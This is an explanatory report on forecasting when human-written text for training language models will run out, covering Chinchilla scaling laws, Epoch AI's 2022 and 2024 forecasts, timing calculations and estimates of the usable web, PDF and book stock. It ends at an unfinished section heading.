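# Forecasting when AI training data will run out: adding data efficiency, synthetic data, algorithmic progress and economics

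## The forecasts so far and what they left out

Developers train large language models on text, most of it written by people and gathered from the web. Since about 2010, their training sets have grown far faster than people write new text. A forecast of data exhaustion estimates when the largest training set would contain all the suitable text in existence. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published the best-known such forecast in November 2022 and revised it in June 2024.

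A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One token is about 0.8 of an English word. The model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. An epoch is one full pass through the text.

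Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train a model. Each token requires about two operations per parameter in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, training compute C is therefore roughly 6ND.

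### The Chinchilla scaling law

Until 2022 most developers spent additional compute on larger models. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested that advice by training more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, so that twice the parameters call for twice the tokens. Chinchilla was the model they built to check the conclusion, and the name has stuck to the formula as well:

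L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. The five constants come from fitting the formula to the results of the training runs. Each penalty shrinks only as its own quantity grows, so even a model with unlimited parameters would still have the full data penalty.

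On a fixed compute budget, more parameters mean fewer tokens. The best split lies where shifting a little compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving gives the growth of each quantity with compute:

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both powers are one half. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the power for data in three ways and got 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54, so the text a compute-optimal model needs grows roughly with the square root of training compute. They projected that a model with 1 trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens and 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, while one with 10 trillion parameters would need 216.2 trillion tokens and 1.30 × 10^28 FLOP. The larger model uses about a hundred times the compute and ten times the text. Under the 2020 advice, the same increase in compute would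 have required only a little over three times the text, so running out would have seemed a distant problem.

The compute-optimal ratio of tokens (D) to parameters (N) is about 20. Substituting N = D/20 into the formula for training compute, C ≈ 6ND, gives C ≈ 0.3D², or D ≈ 1.8√C. A forecaster can use this to convert any compute projection into a projection of compute-optimal data.

Some care is needed with the constants, because the ones published in 2022 were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a figure in the original paper and repeated the fit. The original optimiser had stopped too early, and its constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the paper's other two methods and the Chinchilla model itself. The repaired formula is

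L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it gives a ratio of around 20. The correction matters for forecasting. At 70 tokens per parameter, a given amount of compute calls for almost twice as much text as it does at 20.

Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same compute, so comparing them shows how the formula works. With the repaired constants, Gopher has a parameter penalty of 0.050 and a data penalty of 0.132. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens), and its penalties are 0.081 and 0.075. The predicted loss falls only from 2.00 to 1.97, but on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%.

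The ratio has held up fairly well since. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) showed that the parameter counts behind the original fit were ambiguous, with readings up to 15.2% apart. They refitted the law under three readings and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor shifted the ratio, but it still didn't vary with compute. Adding a fixed amount to every count, or introducing an error that varied with model size, made the ratio drift as compute grew. Such drift would matter more for forecasting than for planning one training run, because a forecast extends the law over several orders of magnitude.

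Two limits of the law matter more for exhaustion dates. First, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs that used less than one epoch of data, so it doesn't account for training on the same text more than once. Second, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is only the ratio that minimises loss for a fixed training budget, and that developers now deliberately go far above it to get smaller models that are cheap to run. A forecast that assumes compute-optimal training can therefore understate how much text developers will want.

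### The 2022 forecast

Epoch AI published its forecast as a paper, *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), and a shorter summary, *Will we run out of ML data?* by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022). Both compare the projected size of training sets with the projected stock of data, for text and for images. Their text figures are in words, and dividing them by 0.8 converts them to tokens, the unit later forecasts use.

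The researchers projected demand for data in two ways. The historical projection extended the past growth of language datasets, which had doubled in size every 15.8 months, with the largest holding about 2 trillion words. The compute projection started from Epoch AI's forecast of available training compute and used the Chinchilla law to calculate the matching dataset size. The researchers added the second projection because they doubted that extending the historical trend would give a reliable forecast, since an abnormally large rise in compute had supported that trend.

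For supply, they split text into high and low quality. High-quality text meant the kind developers commonly used for language models, roughly an even mix of curated sources, such as books and scientific papers, and web text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the curated part from the bottom up:

- digitised books, at 620 billion to 1.8 trillion words;
- scientific papers, at 600 billion to 1 trillion words;
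- public code, at the equivalent of 320 billion to 4.2 trillion words.

They then assumed that these sources made up 30% to 50% of all high-quality text and that the stock grew by 4% a year. The result was about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. Some of the inputs were rough. The remark "I don't trust this estimate" appears in the appendix next to a figure for the number of books published each year.

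Low-quality text was meant to include nearly all other writing and speech that ends up in digital form. The researchers combined several models to estimate how much of it there is. One multiplied world population by the share of people online and by 10,000 to 100,000 words per user per year. Another took the tens of billions of pages in search indexes and assumed 500 to 50,000 words on each. Others started from recorded speech, from large platforms such as YouTube and Twitter, or from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The combined estimate ranged from 70 trillion to 70 quadrillion words, a thousandfold difference.

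The table gives the median exhaustion dates in decimal years, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Stock | Historical projection | Compute projection |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 [2023.5 to 2025.7] | 2024.1 [2023.2 to 2025.3] |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 [2028.4 to 2039.2] | 2040.5 [2034.6 to 2048.9] |
| Images | 2046 [2037 to 2062.8] | 2038.8 [2032 to 2049.8] |

The stock is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, but the forecast interval spans only about eleven years because datasets grow exponentially. If they double every 15.8 months, they grow tenfold in a little over four years, so a tenfold error in the stock moves the date by about that much. An error in the growth rate matters more because it compounds every year. For low-quality text, the choice between the two demand projections moved the median date by eight years.

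That choice hardly mattered for high-quality text. The stock was only about four and a half times the size of the largest dataset, and datasets would grow that much within a few years under either projection. The definition of high-quality text mattered more. If filtered web pages can substitute for books and papers, the stock is much larger than 9 trillion words, and the 2024 revision moved the date to 2028 partly for that reason. The image dates deserve less weight than either set of text dates because the researchers had spent less time on them and suggested reading their image estimates as lower bounds.

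### What the crossing dates do and do not predict

Every date in the table assumes that trends in data use and production will continue and that no major innovation in data efficiency will arrive. Villalobos and colleagues called these assumptions unrealistic and described the uncertainty about the model itself as very high. The intervals in the table do not include that uncertainty, because they reflect only variation in the inputs, with the model's structure held fixed.

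In their summary, Villalobos and colleagues also listed what a better forecast would have to add. Their own made no allowance for synthetic data (training data that a model produces or rewrites), for gains in data efficiency, or for economic pressures and other changes in algorithms. Later work has had to address these omissions. The researchers had some reason to expect data efficiency to improve. Unlabelled text had never been scarce, so few people had tried hard to use less of it, and the researchers suspected that easy gains remained. Their examples were models that look up passages from a store of documents, which learn more from each training example, and EfficientZero, a game-playing system that needed unusually little experience. For high-quality text in particular, they suggested that developers could trade quantity against quality or train filters to pick good text out of poor sources.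 They kept this discussion qualitative, writing that they did not understand data efficiency and data quality well enough to forecast either in detail.

Their overall judgement was much milder than the table. They put the chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow scaling, measured in training compute, by 2040 at about 20%. This figure is an informed opinion, not an output of the model. It came from polling some Epoch AI team members and taking the geometric mean of their answers, which is lower than an ordinary average whenever the answers differ. (Answers of 10% and 40% would give 20%, not 25%.) They expected high-quality text to run out around 2024, so they plainly did not regard that crossing date as the date of a slowdown.

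The formula shows why progress can continue after developers have used all the available text. When a training set reaches the size of the stock, the data penalty B/D^β stops falling, but developers can still reduce the parameter penalty by building larger models on the same text. At the compute-optimal point the two penalties are almost equal, so an unlimited increase in parameters would remove about half of the loss that training can remove. With the repaired constants, a developer with unlimited text would need 50 to 60 times as much compute for the same improvement. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) made a similar calculation in *Will we run out of data?* and estimated that larger models could provide a gain equal to up to two orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before progress by this route levels off. This route is expensive because a very large model costs more to run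 every time someone uses it. But because it remains open, reaching the data limit would first worsen the returns on compute, well before progress stopped.

The crossing date also assumes that nobody reacts. As text becomes scarce relative to compute, developers have more reason to pay for new sources, train on the same text again and look for methods that need less of it. Each of these changes one of the two curves that the forecast assumes will stay on trend. Villalobos and colleagues themselves say the dates might mark a shift from compute to data as the main constraint on growth. The 2022 model cannot estimate how tight the new constraint would be.

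A forecaster first has to define "running out", since the dates for the best text and for all text can be a decade or more apart. The next step is to compare, as the original forecast did, how much human-written text developers can obtain and use with how much they will want once they stop training compute-optimally. It makes sense to add the factors the 2022 model omitted only after these two steps. Repeated passes and better selection come first, because they change how much a model can learn from a fixed body of text. Algorithmic progress follows, with savings in compute separated from savings in text, since a method that saves compute does not necessarily save text. Synthetic data comes next, together with practice on tasks whose answers a computer can check, because it adds material that no count of human writing includes. Prices and budgets come late, because they determine how much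 developers will use each of the other remedies. The last step is to combine the parts into one forecast and test it against what has happened since 2022.

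## Defining the limit and rebuilding the standard forecast

Epoch AI used the simplest definition of the exhaustion date, which is when the largest training set equals the stock of suitable text. Finding this date requires only two curves, one for the stock and one for training set size, and forecasters can check the result against published dataset sizes. But using up the text matters only if developers would have benefited from having more of it.

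A scarcity date takes that into account. It is the date at which one more token of human text becomes worth more to a developer than the compute it displaces. Training a model with N parameters on one more token takes 6N operations. The developer could spend the same operations on N/D extra parameters, since each new parameter has to process all D tokens. Under the Chinchilla formula, the loss reduction from the token divided by the loss reduction from the parameters is

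V = (βB/D^β) / (αA/N^α)

When V is below 1, a larger model is the better use of compute. V equals 1 at the compute-optimal point. When V is above 1, text is the scarcer input.

Text also costs money. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, model the choice between buying more distinct data and paying for compute to train again on data already in hand. Their method gives the Chinchilla split when data is free, and shifts towards smaller datasets and more epochs as data gets more expensive. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measure what a repeated or paraphrased token is worth relative to a fresh one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a repeat is worth 0.5, one fresh token is worth two repeats and takes half the compute. So fresh text can become valuable even while repeating old text still helps.

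Most people who ask about running out probably have a slowdown date in mind, when capabilities measurably improve more slowly than they would have with unlimited text. This date is the hardest to estimate, because it requires both a measure of capability and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) separates several things people mean when they say scaling is "hitting a wall". Loss might stop following the scaling laws, benchmark results might disappoint even though loss stays on track, or both might hold up while further scaling gets harder because money, power or text is scarcer. Epoch AI found only the last of these compelling. It also wrote that public text could plausibly run out before 2027, but that data overall was unlikely to run out by 2030. Both can be true because developers can exhaust one source and keep scaling with others.

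### One example, three dates

Suppose the effective stock stays at 300 trillion tokens and training compute grows fivefold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for frontier language models since 2020. Suppose also that developers train on 100 tokens per parameter, five times the compute-optimal ratio, to get models that are cheaper to run. Training a model with 3 trillion parameters would then use the whole stock and take 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues considered the same degree of overtraining in 2024 and expected developers to reach the limit by 2027, so the example starts at the beginning of that year. From then on, all additional compute goes into larger models trained on the same text.

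The table uses the repaired Chinchilla constants. V and the parameter count are for the start of each year. The last column shows what would happen if developers had unlimited text and kept to 100 tokens per parameter.

| Year | Parameters | V | Fall in loss, text fixed | Fall in loss, text unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3 trillion | 0.50 | 0.0095 | 0.0081 |
| 2028 | 15 trillion | 0.88 | 0.0054 | 0.0061 |
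| 2029 | 75 trillion | 1.54 | 0.0031 | 0.0046 |
| 2030 | 375 trillion | 2.70 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 |

The exhaustion date is the start of 2027. Compute spent on extra tokens would then lower the loss only half as much as the same compute spent on extra parameters. Loss falls slightly faster during 2027 than it would have with unlimited text, because the shortage leads developers back towards the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. However, the resulting larger models cost more to run.

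The scarcity date is early 2028, when V passes 1. The slowdown date depends on the threshold for a measurable slowdown. If the threshold is three-quarters of the improvement that unlimited text would have brought, the slowdown becomes measurable in 2029, when loss falls only about two-thirds as much as it would have with unlimited text. The same facts therefore put the limit in 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on how it is defined.

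The later two dates are less certain than the first. Developers overtrain because smaller models cost less to run, and counting those savings would raise V and move the scarcity date back towards 2027. The slowdown date relies on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to models of at most 16 billion parameters, but the forecast applies it to models more than a thousand times larger. The differences in loss are also only a few thousandths, so an ordinary improvement in training methods could hide them.

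Overfitting could make the slowdown start sooner. A model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training data and gets worse at predicting new data. The Chinchilla formula has no term for this, so in the table a larger model always helps. Bryant and Liu add such a term, and in their formula the lowest achievable loss on a fixed amount of data starts to rise once the model passes a certain size. Even so, progress need not stop suddenly. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that training larger models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens could sustain progress, at a decreasing rate, for three to six more years before it levelled off.

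The published forecasts all give exhaustion dates, so a model builder has to start there.

### The 2024 model

The model that Epoch AI published in 2024 has one part for the stock and two for demand. In compact form, the effective stock in year y is

S(y) = R(y) × q × m

R is the total stock of public human-written text, q is the share good enough to train on, and m adjusts for training on that text several times. With both adjustments, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

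To project how text accumulates, the researchers assumed that each year's writing is proportional to the number of people online:

R(y) = P × ∫ I(x)/I(y₀) dx, from 1950 to y

I(x) is the number of internet users in year x, which the researchers calculated by multiplying world population by an S-shaped curve for the share of people online. P is the amount of text people produced in a reference year y₀. The integral measures all past internet use in units of the reference year's use, so if it equals 12, the stock is twelve times that year's text output. When the researchers tested the form of this curve on Reddit posts, it fit the gradual slowdown in growth better than a plain exponential or a plain S-curve.

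Evidence from search engines suggests that the stock is not growing. Villalobos and colleagues cite a nine-year study by van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder (2016), in which the number of pages in Google's index fluctuated around a stable average. Pages disappear as well as appear, and Google may also deliberately limit the size of its index. For a forecast over a few years, a constant stock is a reasonable first approximation.

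The rebuilt model should measure supply and demand in the same unit. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes the number of distinct tokens, U, from the number a model processes, which is U times the number of epochs. The 300 trillion figure is already adjusted upward for repeated passes. If that adjustment tripled the count, the stock would contain only 100 trillion distinct tokens, and a training set of 100 trillion distinct tokens would use all of them. Comparing that training set with 300 trillion would put the exhaustion date more than a year too late.

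For demand, the historical projection extends past growth in the largest training sets. They had grown by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, and since 10^0.38 is about 2.4, that means 2.4 times a year:

D_H(y) = D₀ × 10^(0.38(y − y₀))

A natural starting point D₀ is the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 in April 2024. Closed developers had mostly stopped publishing such figures, but Villalobos and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra had each used around 5 × 10^25 FLOP. With compute-optimal training, that would correspond to about 13 trillion tokens.

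That conversion is the basis of the compute projection, which applies the compute-optimal rule D ≈ 1.8√C to each future year. With its constants written out, the rule is

D_C(y) = √(20 × C(y)/6)

C(y) is the compute of the largest training run in year y. The researchers took it from an earlier Epoch AI projection, which allowed for limits on spending and hardware. The largest training run that Epoch AI now lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for which the formula gives 41 trillion tokens.

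The two projections stay close for several years. Because data grows with the square root of compute, fivefold yearly growth in compute means 2.2-fold yearly growth in data, slightly below the historical rate of 2.4-fold. The projections separate around 2030, when limits on compute begin to slow the second one.

The researchers gave both equal weight:

F_D(y) = ½(F_H(y) + F_C(y))

Each F is a cumulative distribution that gives the probability that the training set in year y is below a given size. The formula averages the two projections' probabilities, not their growth rates. If the chance that training sets exceed the stock by some year were 90% under the historical projection and 60% under the compute projection, it would be 75% under the mixture. Villalobos and colleagues considered the historical projection simpler but hard to reconcile with reasonable assumptions about compute, and they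 used the mixture to represent their uncertainty between the two. The equal weights are a judgement, and someone with better information about future compute could change them.

Comparing the mixture with the stock gives a median exhaustion date of 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The researchers put the median crossing at around 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Their headline stock is somewhat lower, at 300 trillion tokens, or 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP by the same formula. The difference is about four months of growth at the historical rate.

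### The timing rule

A short formula reproduces most of this. Let demand grow from D₀ at a yearly log rate gD and the stock grow from S at a yearly log rate gS. (A quantity that multiplies by 2.4 each year has a log rate of ln 2.4, or 0.875.) The curves meet when D₀e^(gD·t) = Se^(gS·t), and solving for t gives

t = ln(S/D₀) / (gD − gS)

If the stock stays at 300 trillion tokens and the training set starts at 15 trillion and grows 2.4-fold a year, the data runs out after ln 20 / ln 2.4, or 3.4 years. Counting from April 2024, that is September 2027, close to the published median.

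The baseline fitted the following year well. Growth of 2.4 times from 15 trillion tokens gives 36 trillion for April 2025, which matches Epoch AI's figure for Alibaba's Qwen3, released that month. One entry in the same list, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, is far above the trend. Starting the forecast from that entry would bring the exhaustion date forward to mid-2026. But this total doesn't show how many of the tokens were distinct or written by people, so it is a weak reason to replace the baseline.

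Under this rule, a stock of 100 trillion tokens would last 2.2 years from April 2024, and a stock of 1,000 trillion would last 4.8 years. Uncertainty about the stock therefore accounts for a range from mid-2026 to early 2029. The published interval extends to 2032, so its later years must come mainly from uncertainty about demand, especially the possibility that compute growth slows.

### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

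In 2022 the researchers expected high-quality text to run out in 2024. By their own count it did, since they estimated the supply at 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 was trained on more than that. Developers got past the limit by using text that the 2022 estimate had not counted.

Villalobos and colleagues gave two reasons for the later date. The first estimate had tied the amount of usable web text to the limited supply of curated text. In 2023, Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections. Web text is far more plentiful, so this finding raised the estimated stock fivefold. Also in 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues showed that a model can train on its data for several epochs without much harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

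Under the timing rule, multiplying the stock by k delays exhaustion by ln k / ln 2.4 years if demand grows 2.4-fold a year. Filtered web text therefore added 1.8 years, and repeated passes added 0.8 to 1.8 years. Together they move an exhaustion date in 2024 to between late 2026 and early 2028.

The 2024 forecast also had demand growing faster, which brought the limit closer. Training sets grew 2.4-fold a year in that forecast, compared with 1.7-fold a year, or a doubling every 15.8 months, in the 2022 forecast. With faster growth, each addition to the stock delays the limit by less time. At the old rate, the fivefold gain from filtered web text would have delayed it by three years.

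### One-off gains and lasting changes

Even very large amounts of additional text would delay exhaustion only briefly. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that including closed platforms and private messages could roughly triple the raw stock and delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. The rule gives 1.3 years, probably because their mixture grows more slowly than 2.4-fold a year in later years. They estimated that a 50% larger stock would add less than a year, and the rule gives under six months.

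A change in a growth rate widens or narrows the gap between the curves every year. The table changes one input at a time, starting in April 2024.

| Change to the baseline | Years to exhaustion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | September 2027 |
| Stock five times larger | 5.3 | mid-2029 |
| Stock grows 5% a year | 3.6 | late 2027 |
| Demand grows 3.7-fold a year | 2.3 | August 2026 |
| Demand grows 1.7-fold a year | 5.6 | late 2029 |
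| Demand grows 1.2-fold a year | 16.4 | 2040 |
| Demand grows no faster than the stock | no crossing | none |

The 3.7-fold rate is Epoch AI's more recent estimate of how fast language datasets are growing. Using it instead of 2.4 makes the date more than a year earlier, even though the supply of text is unchanged.

If new methods halved the human text needed for a given result every year, and developers otherwise kept to the same path, demand for human text would grow 1.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. Exhaustion would then move from 2027 to 2040, as the 1.2-fold row shows. With slightly faster improvement, demand would never catch up with the stock. A single halving with no further progress would have the same effect as doubling the stock, delaying exhaustion by less than ten months.

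A lasting change also delays exhaustion more if it starts early. In the baseline forecast, the largest training set reaches 150 trillion tokens, half the effective stock, in December 2026. If demand growth slowed to 1.2-fold a year only at that point, the stock would run out in September 2030, a decade earlier than if growth had slowed to that rate in 2024.

For the same reason, a forecaster can't work out the delay from each factor separately and add up the years. A stock five times as large delays the date by 1.8 years when demand grows 2.4-fold a year, and by almost nine years when it grows 1.2-fold. The forecaster has to enter each new factor into the formula as a change to S, D₀, gD or gS, then calculate the date from all of them together.

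## Estimating how much human data can be used

The stock is the least certain input in the timing rule. Before it is adjusted for repeated passes over the data, the stock is the number of distinct usable tokens, which equals the raw stock multiplied by the usable share. A forecaster can check this number against real datasets.

### From web pages to tokens

Nobody has a list of every web page, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index from word frequencies. They chose 100 words, from common to rare, measured how often each appears in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index would contain about 250 billion pages. Each word gives a separate estimate, and the median was also 250 billion, with a 95% interval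 of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

Google's result counts are an unreliable basis for this estimate. The counts Google supplies to programmers are about twice as high as those on its ordinary search page. The researchers used the higher counts, and using the lower ones would roughly halve the estimate.

The average page in Common Crawl had about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. With these central values, the raw stock is

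250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median of 510 trillion tokens comes from a simulation that drew each input at random from its range. The ranges extend further towards more tokens than towards fewer. For example, the number of pages could be almost five times its central value but is unlikely to be less than two-fifths of it. The 95% interval for the estimate is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens.

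A projection from the number of internet users provides a cross-check. Statistics from large platforms suggested that people uploaded 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens in 2024, implying a total of 3,100 trillion over all years. This total is six times the index estimate, but it includes text behind logins, so it is only an upper bound for the public web.

Most of this text is poor training material. Villalobos and colleagues were 95% confident that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. They relied partly on a 2023 experiment by Marion and colleagues, who scored pages by how well a language model could predict them. The best results came from keeping half of an already filtered collection, which was 10% of the original crawl.

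The geometric mean of the 10% to 40% range is 20%. Applying that share to the 510 trillion tokens gives 102 trillion distinct usable tokens, and tripling that to account for repeated passes gives about 300 trillion, the forecast's headline figure. This estimate is probably slightly too high, because the usable share applies to text without duplicates, whereas the 510 trillion tokens include duplicates.

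### Checking the estimate against open datasets

No one appears to have re-estimated the whole stock since 2024, and press coverage in August 2026 still relied on Epoch AI's forecast. But several groups have since processed most of Common Crawl and published what was left, which allows a partial check.

Common Crawl contains about 75 billion distinct addresses, or 130 trillion raw tokens by the method above. Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) is a deduplicated collection of 23.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, with 24 trillion tokens, or 18% of the raw total. Google's index has about 3.3 times as many pages as Common Crawl, so if the other pages are similar, the whole index would yield about 80 trillion tokens. This is close to the 102 trillion calculated above, although both figures depend on the same uncertain page count.

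Documents in Essential-Web average about 1,000 tokens, compared with the 1,750 that 7,000 bytes would give. Menus, footers and similar clutter probably account for much of the difference. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that only 58% of Common Crawl's captures since 2019 had at least 500 characters of main text. That does not justify cutting the token count by 42%, because the average page length already includes the nearly empty pages.

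The largest open multilingual collection, *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), is slightly bigger, with 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages extracted from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. To save computation, the team removed duplicates in English, Russian and Chinese only within each crawl, so a page collected in several crawls can appear more than once. Readers who inspected samples also found stray menu items, cut-off text or similar faults in roughly a third of the English documents. The collection therefore contains less than 30 trillion tokens of distinct, clean text.

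Common Crawl also fails to fetch some good pages it has discovered. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) estimates that one 2024 crawl left 58 million high-quality pages unvisited, or about 58 billion tokens. Many of these pages were on news sites and in scholarly repositories. Multiplying by more than a hundred crawls gives around 6 trillion tokens, but Ostendorff offers this figure only as an illustration, since different crawls may miss the same pages.

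A better crawler could collect more good pages. Roughly half the variation in quality scores is between websites, so a few pages from a site help predict the quality of the rest. In simulations, sampling three pages per site and then concentrating on the best sites yielded up to 7.8 times as many good pages per download as visiting every site equally. Ostendorff has not yet tested this on the live web.

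### Why the usable share is not a constant

Filters leave very different amounts of text from the same archive, Common Crawl. FineWeb-Edu selects educational pages and has 1.3 trillion tokens. DCLM-baseline takes the top 10% of documents after deduplication and basic filtering, which leaves 3.6 trillion. Essential-Web keeps 24 trillion and labels each document so that users can do their own filtering.

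The best filter depends on how much text a training run needs. A compute-optimal model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 trillion tokens, which DCLM-baseline could supply without repetition. A model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion, so it would have to go through the same collection five or six times. After enough repetition, a new page of middling quality teaches the model more than another pass over an excellent one. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the strictest filters improved benchmark scores but removed 90% of the data, which made them less suitable for runs as long as the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1.

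The usable share therefore rises as training runs grow, and forecasters should not treat it as independent of how many times the data can be repeated. Using the highest value for both would assume that even the worst accepted pages are worth training on five times.

The share also depends on how developers measure quality. They usually score pages with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise text that resembles a set of good examples. When Ostendorff compared ten classifiers, the DCLM classifier gave the typical non-English website a score of 0.29 and the typical English one 0.0005, while one of the Nemotron classifiers scored English higher, at 0.49 to 0.37. A usable share measured with one classifier in one language may be a poor guide to the share in another language.

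Filtering removes a smaller share of the text from better sources. *The German Commons* (2025), a collection of openly licensed German text, kept 155 billion of its initial 305 billion tokens, or 51%. That is above the range for web pages, but librarians, editors and others had already selected this material.

### PDFs, books and scientific papers

By the start of 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, had "effectively exhausted" Common Crawl's ordinary web pages. Its researchers turned to PDFs, which earlier datasets had ignored. PDFs make up only 0.6% of the crawl but tend to be long documents such as reports and manuals, and the researchers recovered more than 3 trillion tokens from them (*FinePDFs*, 2025).

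Processing PDFs was harder than processing web pages. A PDF records where to draw each character, so software has to reconstruct the order of the text, and scanned pages need optical character recognition. Common Crawl had also truncated files larger than 1 megabyte for most of its history. Hugging Face tried to download 303 million incomplete PDFs again and retrieved 162 million, partly because many of the old links were dead.

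Adding 3 trillion tokens from PDFs to the 24 trillion in Essential-Web increases the total by an eighth. If PDFs add the same proportion to the whole index, they delay when the data runs out by less than two months.

Scientific papers may offer even less additional data. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open language model, describes a separate collection of 101 million academic PDFs with 972 billion tokens. That is within the 2022 forecast's range for all scientific papers, which converts to 750 billion to 1.25 trillion tokens. Either developers can already obtain most scientific papers, or the estimate was too low.

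The 2022 estimate for digitised books converts to 0.8 to 2.3 trillion tokens, which is tiny compared with the web, even if each token is more useful. Archives that search engines barely reach may hold more text. *Common Corpus* (2025) gathers about 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed text and suggests that this is only a fraction of what exists, because major open collections are hard to find online.

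### Blocked crawlers and pages written by AI

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, or forbid AI training in their terms of use. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used dataset of cleaned web text, had come under restrictions within one year.

A one-off loss of 5% brings the exhaustion date forward by about three weeks. If the same loss recurred every year, the baseline date would move by about two months. Token counts may understate the harm, though, if the owners of the most useful sites are the most likely to object. They may also overstate it, because developers can still have copies from before the restriction, and some crawlers ignore such requests. (The legal risk of using those copies is a separate cost.)

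AI-written pages are a bigger change to the live web. Visokay and colleagues ran detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the detectors' mistakes using benchmarks and pages from before 2022. They estimated that 24% of pages with enough text to judge contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 33% on English-only pages and 17% on pages without English. It was 30% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites.

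*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported a much lower figure from the same archive, with only 10% of the English pages sampled in July 2026 showing significant signs of AI authorship. Both studies used the Open Pangram detector, but this one reported the share of pages flagged, without the statistical correction. The correction and different thresholds for flagging a page may explain much of the gap. Until someone reconciles the two results, 10% to 33% is a fair range for English.

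The studies agree more closely on new pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found signs of AI in over a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and these are not a random subset, according to Pew's methodology.

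AI-generated text mainly affects how fast the stock of human text grows, and doesn't remove human text that developers have already archived. Villalobos and colleagues allowed for growth of 0% to 10% a year in the indexed web. If a third of new text comes from AI, the upper limit for growth in human text falls to about 6% a year.

A developer who depended on fresh crawls would be worse off. The growth rate that Visokay and colleagues measured implies an AI share of about 11% in January 2025, so the human share fell from 89% to 76% in nineteen months. If the total number of pages stayed constant, human-written pages were disappearing from the live web at about 10% a year. Under the timing rule, a stock shrinking at that rate runs out about four months earlier than a constant one. This estimate assumes that all pages are equally long and counts AI-edited pages as a total loss, which overstates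 the loss when a model only polished a human article.

### Counting each language separately

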